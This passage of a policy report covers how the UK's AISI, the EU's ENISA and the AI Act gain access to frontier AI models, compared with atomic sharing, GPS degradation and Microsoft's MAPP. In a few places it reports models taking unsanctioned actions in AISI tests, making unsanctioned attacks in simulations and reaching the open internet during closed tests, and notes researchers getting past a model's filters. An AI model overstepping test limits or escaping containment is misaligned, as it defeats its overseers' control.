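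It is also unclear when the request began. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That is possible only if the White House had made the request by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests an earlier start. AISI's test of Astra doesn't rule that out, since American agencies may have finished with Astra first. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it held back Mythos 5.1.

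The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising that report, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and mentions no British concession in return. While the request was in force, AISI described the new security measures for its own tests and published its finding that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Both may have helped its case in Washington, but the timing is weak evidence that they did.

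Britain didn't soften its public position on regulation. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies running critical infrastructure. Burnham had already promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to pursue common safety standards in 2027.

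The reversal allowed American companies to share models with AISI but did not require them to. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published parallel studies of how Mythos 5 had misbehaved in AISI's summer tests, so they were clearly still cooperating, though on a four-month-old model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and on 1 December AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't get that version, so AISI had regained special access. It is less certain that AISI had also regained early access, because its summary does not give the date it received the model. The fastest successful attack took just over five hours, so AISI might have completed the whole study in the two weeks after the launch.

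### Why Washington wanted to go first

The official who spoke to Politico explained the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported the second reason.

The second reason extends the argument for Project Glasswing to countries. If a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies rely on, every extra organisation that holds the model could find those flaws too, or have the model stolen by someone who would. But a review of a few weeks is too short to fix many of them. By November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The argument is also weak for a model that is about to be released to the public, because giving one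 allied tester access a few weeks early adds little risk. It is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic never planned to release to everyone.

AISI's own record gave Washington a better argument than either of these. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's summer test. AISI left internet access on as standard practice at the time but no longer does. An American official could reasonably ask to see better controls before sending AISI a stronger model. That concern would apply equally to American testers and to the companies, though. On 9 September Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed.

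Some of the resistance was political. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued more carefully that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

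AISI can't block a release, so "govern" overstates what it does. It can publish results that embarrass a company, as it did with Astra, and an administration that wants American models to sell well abroad might dislike that. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested instead that Britain had lost early access to American software because it regulates online speech.

Britain officially replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, shutting AISI out also deprives the United States of a tester. American customers of GPT-6 Astra know about its attacks on simulated software projects partly because a British institute looked for them.

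The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", so governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might have changed Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 if the company was free to choose, but it would have had less effect if the White House made the decision. A company facing a British order to hand over a model and an American order to withhold it would probably obey the American one, because the American government can stop it exporting anything. A company could also avoid the British requirement by launching later in Britain, or not at all.

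The quick reversal counts against McBride's prediction, but it also shows that AISI's position had little protection. Shutting Britain out of atomic research in 1946 took an act of Congress. This time one White House office made a request, and neither company is known to have objected.

### Europe asks for Mythos

The EU fared worse than Britain from the start. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, according to The Next Web. They had learned that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, but no European institution could see the findings.

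That demand mixed two different needs. A bank mainly needs to know about the flaws in its own software and get the repairs, which it can do without using Mythos. A central bank that supervises hundreds of banks has to judge how exposed they are to attackers who will soon have a similar model, so it needs either the model or test results from someone it trusts.

On 11 May, Politico reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was in talks with OpenAI about a new model that could find and exploit flaws, while still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* described competitors positioning themselves as alternatives. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They warned that EU cybersecurity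 rules weren't ready for the new hacking tools and asked that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to make the request in person. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The June reports that ENISA had received access were premature, because it had only been invited.

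The two sides then had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said they needed a framework for "secure access". According to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the talks covered how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Anthropic has to trust ENISA not to leak the model, while ENISA has to let an American company, subject to American law, handle requests that may reveal where European networks are weak.

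The June export order interrupted these talks, and it is unclear how much of ENISA's delay came from the order and how much from the terms. On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI had moved faster, and ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and also had GPT-6 Astra, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

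| Model | Released | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to chosen partners | Tested it and published results in April | No access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to chosen partners | Tested it, but lost access during the June order | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
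| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | Access within about a week of release |

The last row shows that even the faster company gave ENISA its model only after release, whereas AISI had helped to examine Astra before it went on sale. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, so ENISA's results may be hard to compare with AISI's.

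### What the Commission can demand

The same article called ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the EU's AI Act at work, which seems to give the Act too much credit. ENISA advises on cybersecurity, while the AI Office inside the Commission enforces the Act. Anthropic gave ENISA access by agreement, and the Commission has not said whether the threat of its new powers influenced the company's decision. The Commission had said only that it would seek access to models if necessary.

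Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. RUSI points to two articles of the Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, including safety test results. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Commission may order an evaluation only if the documents don't show whether a developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning risk from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. The Commission can ask for access over the internet or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. Its request must state the purpose and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual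 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

No other government covered here has published powers like these. RUSI contrasts the Commission's published legal basis with Washington's classified threshold.

But the Commission generally can't use these powers before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the training threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a frontier model during training but have to wait until launch to examine it. Unlike officials who only receive advance notice from a company, it can then insist on a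 test.

In the invented case of Heron, the Commission's powers would certainly apply by 26 May, the day of general release. The powers would probably apply from 12 May if European companies were among the 25 business customers. They might apply from 14 April if one of the forty trusted partners were a French bank, because the Act counts supplying a model commercially in the EU as placing it on the market, even when few customers get it. Developers who want to postpone European scrutiny of a restricted model therefore have an incentive to choose no European partners, which would leave European defenders without the model.

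The Commission's authority over Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Anthropic released it only to American organisations, so at first the Commission probably had none. But the Act regulates models, and Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public. The Commission could argue that Anthropic put the model on the EU market by selling Fable 5.1, and that a proper evaluation needs a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could answer that the safeguards are part of what it placed on the market. Neither side is known to have tested the point.

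Even a strong legal claim could conflict with American export controls. If Commerce repeated its June order, a developer could face a European fine for withholding a model and American criminal penalties for handing it over. The Commission could restrict the model's sale in Europe, but that would hurt European customers because of a decision made in Washington, and it still wouldn't get the model tested.

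Staffing also limits the AI Office. The Next Web reported that it began enforcement with a team of 36, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff and three years of practice. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that shows AISI an embarrassing flaw can expect a report and some advice, but the AI Office could use the same flaw as evidence against the company. So legal powers may get the Commission models that companies would rather not submit, but may also mean it gets less of the informal early access that AISI has had. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but does not define the phrase.

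### Governments that can only ask

Most countries have neither a large testing institute nor a law like the EU's, but Mythos Preview still worried their finance ministries. Jones reported that ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what the model could do to the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Most of them could do little more than give it their attention. Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries in June, but the company chose the members.

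A foreign organisation that wants a restricted model may now need the US government's consent as well. The White House disputes that it approves new partners, but under Anthropic's rules the US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. A European grid operator that wants to use Mythos to attack a copy of its own control system would therefore have to persuade American officials.

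Some researchers work from the documents instead. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the aim as judging how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not evaluating the models. Outsiders can use this method to show that a company has left something out, but not to check whether a reported test result is right.

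Governments can also learn from countries with better access. AISI agreed in May to share research findings and good testing practice with Australia's AI safety institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. Such partners can learn how to run tests, but what they learn about a new American model's results depends on what its developer lets AISI share.

Some governments were already backing their own models before the June order. RUSI lists Latam-GPT, a Latin American project that Chile's president announced in February, and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI warned that American restrictions may lead countries to rely even more on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. In Britain, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans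 for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The Commission proposed laws to expand European computing capacity.

These projects could protect a country from losing its everyday AI services overnight. They do much less to help a government anticipate what attackers will be able to do next year. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability, so a ministry that tests only open models learns about each dangerous new capability months after those with access to the closed models get it. Moving to Qwen also replaces dependence on Washington with some dependence on a Chinese company, which can't take back the weights it has published but could stop publishing new ones.

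## Three older technologies that a few received first

Britain has waited for American technology before. In 1946 a new US law cut it off from atomic research that it had helped to start, and full sharing did not resume for 12 years. By contrast, the White House reversed its 2026 request about AISI within weeks. Two later arrangements also favoured some users over others. The United States gave its armed forces a better GPS signal than the public got, and since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its software shortly before releasing fixes.

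What outsiders needed in order to catch up varied a great deal, and so did the time it took them.

| | Atomic research | Satellite navigation (GPS) | Microsoft's advance notice | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who came first | The United States, with Britain and Canada as partial partners | American and allied forces | About 100 security companies | Developers' staff, then testers and trusted partners |
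| Owner | US government | US government | Microsoft | Mostly private developers |
| What others needed | Uranium, reactors and processing plants | Their own satellites, or a correction broadcast from the ground | The description of a flaw, or the repair itself | A copy of the weights, or the chips and skill to train a rival |
| Length of the advantage | Four years over the Soviet Union, seven over Britain | Ten years of deliberate degradation | Hours to about two weeks, every month | Weeks to months |

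### The agreement at Quebec

Scientists in Britain led the early work on the atomic bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235 rather than the tons others had assumed. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in as little as two years. In October President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By mid-1942 the Americans were planning to spend $85 million, and Britain could no longer bargain as an equal.

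On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec that joined the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, to the American one. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. Because the Americans bore most of the cost, Churchill agreed that the president would set the terms for any industrial benefits after the war, and gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair.

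The agreement also set different levels of access to information. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian ran the collaboration, and its members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange ideas freely with people working on the same part of the research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would agree on access case by case, subject to the committee's approval. Britain was therefore less sure of getting the engineering knowledge it would need to build a bomb alone than of getting the science.

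In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full atomic collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. The collaboration ended within two years without Britain's agreement.

### How Britain lost access

The fullest short account of the break is *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which Arneson wrote for colleagues at the State Department, where he handled atomic affairs. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Their officials then tried for months to turn it into an agreement but failed.

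The Americans raised two main objections. First, the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a new agreement might become public and upset the talks on international control of atomic energy. Second, Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that it was wise to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

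Prime Minister Clement Attlee replied that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic work during the war and was now entitled to help restarting it. He also complained that the Americans cooperated far more willingly on raw materials, where they gained, than in areas where Britain would gain. Truman answered that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included reactor designs. Although Attlee had the stronger argument on fairness, Truman controlled the designs. Loose wording in an access agreement usually favours whoever holds the technology, which is a reason to worry about the undefined "appropriate" in Executive Order 14409.

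Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946), which barred any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material for power. An American who passed on such data to help a foreign nation risked 20 years in prison, or death if the aim was to injure the United States. These rules made no exception for Britain, which had signed the Quebec Agreement.

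Most members of Congress didn't know about that agreement because it was still secret. The coalition that asked Trump in September 2026 to publish the federal review framework had a similar worry about Congress.

### Nine topics in exchange for uranium

Uranium ore was the one thing Britain still had that the Americans wanted. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split newly available ore equally. Britain had no reactors yet, so its stocks grew far beyond its needs while the American programme ran short.

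The Americans reopened talks in November 1947 with five aims, four of which concerned ore. They wanted to dispose of the British stockpile, get a satisfactory share of the Belgian Congo's production, limit future storage in Britain, and win British help in negotiating for South African uranium. They also wanted to tidy up the wartime agreements. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and gave the United States most of the available ore. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, within the limits of American law, and Arneson conceded that even there his government had shared less than Britain would have liked.

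Britain got a poor deal in this trade, but without the ore it might have got nothing. AISI's closest equivalent is its skill at testing models, which Washington could give up far more easily than it could have given up uranium.

### A British bomb, and sharing restored

A small group of ministers decided on 8 January 1947 that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. The government told Parliament 16 months later. William Penney, who led the work on the weapon, had been at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, so Britain started with some of what its scientists had learned there. Penney's team exploded a device of about 25 kilotons aboard a ship off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision and just over seven years after the first American test.

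The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked with Peierls in Birmingham and later at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets many of the wartime secrets. The 1946 Act could not have prevented leaks that happened before Congress passed it, but it delayed an ally that obeyed the rules while the main adversary already had much of the information.

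British leaders hoped their 1952 test would persuade the Americans to resume full sharing. But a month later the United States tested its first thermonuclear device, a far more powerful kind of bomb, and Britain was years behind again.

Sharing resumed in steps. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the Act, which had forbidden such communication, so that certain restricted data could go to other nations if the president approved the exchange and the congressional committee on atomic energy knew about it. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954* argued for going further. It said that allies who knew more could plan their own defence and would be more willing to stand with the United States in a crisis, which would give Washington "greater freedom of action" to use atomic weapons. The UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy Agreements*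 lists a June 1955 agreement on atomic information for mutual defence.

Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1957. On 3 July 1958, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that restored close cooperation, including the exchange of classified information on the production and use of nuclear weapons, according to CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)*. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". The agreement is still in force, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* includes amendments up to 25 July 2024.

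Britain regained full access only after it had largely stopped needing that access to build a bomb. Historians can't cleanly separate the causes of this change. Britain had shown that it could build these weapons without help, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had frightened Washington into valuing its allies' scientists.

### Why a model is not a bomb

Secrecy was only part of what kept other countries from building atomic bombs. In August 1945 the American government published a general account of the physics and the methods it had used. Any country with good scientists could read it, but most still couldn't make a bomb because they lacked the ore, the reactors and the plants to separate fissile material.

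Training a frontier model has a similar bottleneck in chips and electricity, so controlling who can build one may work a little like controlling uranium. But a thief who gets a finished model's weights can copy them in hours at most and run them on rented computers. Unlike someone who stole an atomic bomb and had only that bomb, the thief can run as many copies as they can find computers for. The advantage of being first to possess a model is therefore much easier to lose than the advantage of being first to build one.

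British scientists worked alongside American ones and learned how parts of the atomic bomb worked, which shortened Britain's own project. Testers at AISI, by contrast, learn what an American model can do but very little about how to train one, so losing access would leave Britain with less to build on than it had in 1946.

Ownership may be the largest difference. The 1946 Act transferred all the government's atomic weapons, plants and technical information to a public body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons and required an FBI investigation before anyone working for a contractor could see restricted data. The security clearances that the NSA reportedly wants for cryptography research would be a narrow version of that rule. No company lost sales when Washington shut Britain out, but AI developers lose customers when the government restricts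 a model. This gives them a reason to push back, as OpenAI politely did in June.

Nationalisation also brought some protections that the 2026 framework lacks, at least in public. Before the Commission could license any civilian use, the president had to report to Congress on its likely social and economic effects, and 90 days of a congressional session then had to pass. Licences had to be nonexclusive, and the Commission had to refuse or restrict any that would help create a monopoly.

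### Two grades of satellite signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites, the first launched in 1978. Each one broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive, multiplies by the speed of light to get the distance, and uses the distances from at least four satellites to calculate where it is. Timing has to be precise because an error of a tenth of a microsecond makes a distance wrong by 30 metres.

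The designers of GPS provided a coarse signal for anyone and a more precise, encrypted one for the military. In early tests the coarse signal had errors of roughly 20 to 30 metres, where they had expected about 100. The Defense Department worried that an enemy could use it to guide weapons, so from March 1990 it added errors on purpose, a policy called selective availability. It made the satellites' timing drift in a pattern that looked random, and only receivers with the right cryptographic key could correct for the drift.

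Under this policy, the government promised civilians a horizontal position accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time, and a height accurate to within 156 metres. The standard for authorised users, who were the American forces and the allied forces to whom Washington gave keys, was about 22 metres horizontally. The keys expired, so a captured receiver would eventually stop working properly, and the United States could cut off an ally by not renewing them.

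The military soon had to suspend the policy because it didn't have enough military receivers for the 1991 Gulf War. In the months before the war, it bought thousands of civilian receivers for its troops, then turned off the added errors so that those receivers would work well. It restored the errors afterwards.

### Correcting the signal from the ground

Civilian users found a legal way round the restriction, called differential GPS. Suppose engineers put a receiver on a lighthouse whose exact position they know. The receiver measures its distance from one satellite as 20,200,080 metres, but it can calculate that the true distance is 20,200,000. It broadcasts the 80-metre error, which nearby ships subtract from their own measured distance to that satellite. A ship 100 kilometres away has almost the same error, because the satellite is so much further from both of them, so corrections like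 this one bring the ship's calculated position to within a few metres of its true one.

This method removes both deliberate errors and natural ones, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so a civilian with corrections could get a more accurate position than a soldier without them. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations in the 1990s to guide ships into harbour, so one part of the American government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding.

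Selective availability still had some value, because a correction station has to be fairly close to the receiver and an army attacking a distant target wouldn't usually have one there. But a capable enemy could build stations in its own territory, so the restriction most hindered people who posed no threat, such as hikers and owners of small boats, whose positions could be off by up to 100 metres.

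In 1996 President Clinton announced that the United States intended to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within a decade. He ended the practice on the night of 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers around the world became up to ten times more accurate within minutes, without any new equipment. His administration said the military had learned to deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal everywhere. The government later decided that its newer satellites wouldn't be able to add errors to the signal.

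### Europe built Galileo anyway

The European Commission proposed its own satellite system, Galileo, in 1999. European governments committed to it in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. They wanted the industry and the jobs, but they also pointed out that GPS was still controlled by a foreign military that could degrade the signal again or turn it off.

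The Pentagon objected, partly because Galileo's planned signals would have overlapped with a new military GPS signal, making it difficult to jam one without the other. The two sides settled the issue in 2004. Galileo's first test satellite launched in December 2005, and initial services began in December 2016, more than 14 years after the political decision. The system cost about €10 billion. Since January 2023 it has offered the public free corrections that bring accuracy to about 20 centimetres. Like GPS, Galileo also has an encrypted service that only users approved by governments may receive.

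The Commission's proposal may have encouraged Clinton to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal, but he had promised to do so in 1996, before the proposal, so his decision is weak evidence that the threat of competition worked. The evidence that restoring access didn't restore trust is stronger. Something similar may be happening in AI. Several British defence companies announced plans for a sovereign model after the American restrictions of 2026, and the return of access hasn't obviously changed their minds.

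### What GPS shares with Mythos

Selective availability is the closest precedent for selling one model in two versions. All GPS users received signals from the same satellites, but only those with a key got full accuracy. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, vetting determines who gets the better version. In both cases the better version already existed, so withholding it saved the provider little or nothing, and the only purpose was to keep it from dangerous users.

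The restriction on GPS was crude because the satellites couldn't distinguish between users. To keep the accurate signal from an enemy, the military had to keep it from every civilian, including Americans. Anthropic faced much the same problem in June 2026, when it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones and withdrew both models from everybody. Its problem was temporary, but the GPS limitation was permanent because receivers don't send anything back to the satellites. Each request to an AI model reaches the developer's servers, so developers can restrict access much more narrowly and monitor users far more closely than the military could through GPS.

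Workarounds exist in AI too. People can give a weaker public model better tools, run many copies of it, or find a way past a stronger model's filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. As with differential GPS, people with skill and money can use these methods more easily than ordinary users.

The US government paid for GPS and made the signal free to use. Serving one more user costs nothing, so scarcity was never a reason to ration it. An AI developer, however, pays for the computing behind each answer, so it might limit early access because it is short of chips, even when it says the reason is safety.

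Copying Galileo's approach would be harder in AI. Knowing one's position to within a few metres was about as useful in 2016 as in 2002, so Europe could spend 14 years on its system and still end up with something worth having. A country that spent even three years matching the best model of 2026 would finish far behind the frontier. To keep up, it would have to pay for new training every few months.

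### Early warning from Microsoft

The precedent that most resembles current AI practice comes from a private company, Microsoft, which normally releases security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can learn of a flaw from its repair, so each release starts a race between attackers and defenders over the machines that haven't installed the update yet. In October 2008 Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to help security companies prepare for this race.

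In *Inside the MAPP program*, Van Horenbeeck (2012) explained how the program worked when he managed it. Shortly before each update, partners received a technical description of each flaw, steps for recognising a file or message that would trigger it, and signs that an attack had happened. They also received a proof of concept, a harmless file containing the condition that triggers the flaw. Partners used these to write detection rules for products such as antivirus software, but couldn't release the rules before Microsoft released the update.

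The detection rules mattered most for organisations that installed updates late. Many large companies first test each update against their own software, and the rules could block attacks in the meantime. Before the programme, security companies needed hours or days after each update to write the rules.

Membership cost nothing, but partners had to serve enough customers, show that they could protect them, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Most partners got the details 24 hours ahead. A smaller group got them earlier, sometimes as much as two weeks ahead, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). The partners' advantage ended when the update came out and began again the next month.

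Van Horenbeeck acknowledged that the programme could do nothing about flaws Microsoft didn't yet know about. Those are the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners look for. He also recognised that partners might misuse what they received, and he relied on legal agreements and short notice to limit the damage.

### The leak of 2012

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match information it had given to partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP).

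In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls but did not describe how.

The known harm was small. Microsoft became aware of the code only after the update had come out, and it knew of no public code that let attackers run their own programs through the flaw. But a partner had passed on confidential material that Microsoft couldn't take back, and expulsion was the only penalty it announced.

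### SharePoint in July 2025

In 2025, a much more serious suspicion of a leak arose over flaws in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. The flaws affected the version that customers run on their own servers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, demonstrates the weakness at a hacking competition in Berlin and wins $100,000 |
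| 24 June and 3 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP partners |
| 7 July | Microsoft notifies partners again; attackers first try to use the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a repair, which turns out to be incomplete |
| 18 July | Researchers see large-scale attacks; one group starts deploying ransomware |
| 22 July | Microsoft has issued fuller repairs for every supported version and blames three groups based in China |

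Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) identified two of those groups as working for the Chinese state. The third, which deployed the ransomware, was probably also based in China. Victims included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative ran the Berlin competition, thought someone in MAPP had most likely used the information to build the attacks. He also thought it reasonable to speculate that the leak came from a company in China, though he added that nobody knew which one (Babu, *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*). The Chinese government denied any involvement in the hacking.

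The dates partly support Childs. They match the programme's different notice periods, since 3 July was five days before the update and 7 July was one day before. A partner told on 24 June or 3 July had time to leak the details, but one told on 7 July would have had only hours before the attacks began. Any leak is therefore more likely to have come from the partners with longer notice, which were supposed to be the more trusted ones.

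Another possible explanation is that other hackers went looking for the weakness after Khoa showed in May that it existed. A leak also explains only the early attempts. The Wire China describes a massive global campaign on 7 July, but Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that researchers at Eye Security first saw large-scale attacks on 18 July. By then attackers had been able to study the incomplete update for ten days, so much of the damage may have come from the update's flaws and not from early notice of it.

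### A rule about disclosure laws

The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies among the roughly 100 on Microsoft's list of partners. Twelve of them were also official technical supporters of a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security. Ten of those were in the top tier, meaning they submitted at least 20 flaws a year. Microsoft was therefore sending information about flaws to companies that also reported flaws to an intelligence service its customers had reason to fear. This doesn't prove that any partner submitted Microsoft's confidential notices, but it shows how easily one could have.

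A Chinese regulation of 2021 requires companies to report software flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, found that the Ministry of State Security can see the reports. If a notice from Microsoft counts as a discovery, a partner that got five days' notice had to tell the government at least three days before the update, while one that got 24 hours' notice could legally wait until the update was public.

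Microsoft had already removed two Chinese partners, Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the US government put export controls on both. In 2021 it looked into two Chinese partners after Chinese state hackers broke into its email software on a huge scale, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Wire China.

In July 2025, Microsoft set new limits for partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, according to *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (Bloomberg Law, August 2025). Several Chinese companies stopped receiving proof-of-concept code. Microsoft wouldn't name them or say how its investigation had ended, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

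The current rules, which Microsoft publishes, have four tiers:

- MAPP Entry gives general information six hours before the update. Companies that have to report flaws under their countries' laws can't rise above this tier and never receive proof-of-concept code.
- Entry+ gives 24 hours' notice to partners with no such duty.
- The Advance Notification Service gives five days' notice to experienced partners that share information about threats.
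- Validate, which is by invitation only, is for a few highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance.

Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, argued for keeping China's companies in the programme because their membership gave the United States a better view of what China could do. Cary pointed out that Microsoft also has to protect its customers in China, who rely on Chinese security products. Six hours' notice is a compromise that leaves those customers with some protection and gives a leaker much less time.

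Microsoft's rule is better than the export order of June 2026, which sorted people by nationality, a poor guide to whether a particular person will pass anything on. Microsoft looked at whether a law could force a partner to hand over what it received, which is a risk even when the partner is honest. The rule is still blunt, because it treats a careful Chinese company like a careless one. Its reasoning could also be used against American companies. If the NSA got the first look at cryptographic discoveries that it reportedly wants, foreign partners could argue that American AI developers face mandatory disclosure too.

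### Why a notice is easier to manage than a model

MAPP is closer than either government precedent to the schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI run. In all three, a company owns what it shares, writes the rules, sorts applicants into tiers and removes those that break their contracts. Microsoft's scheme is more open in one respect, because it publishes its partners' names. The Wire China could therefore compare them with a Chinese government database and find the overlap. The US government has withheld the names of its trusted partners, so reporters cannot run the same check on them.

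Microsoft also requires partners to show that early notice helps. They must report 10 days after each update, and again after 30 days with details of which flaws their products now block and data on how those protections performed. Partners that don't meet these requirements can lose their place.

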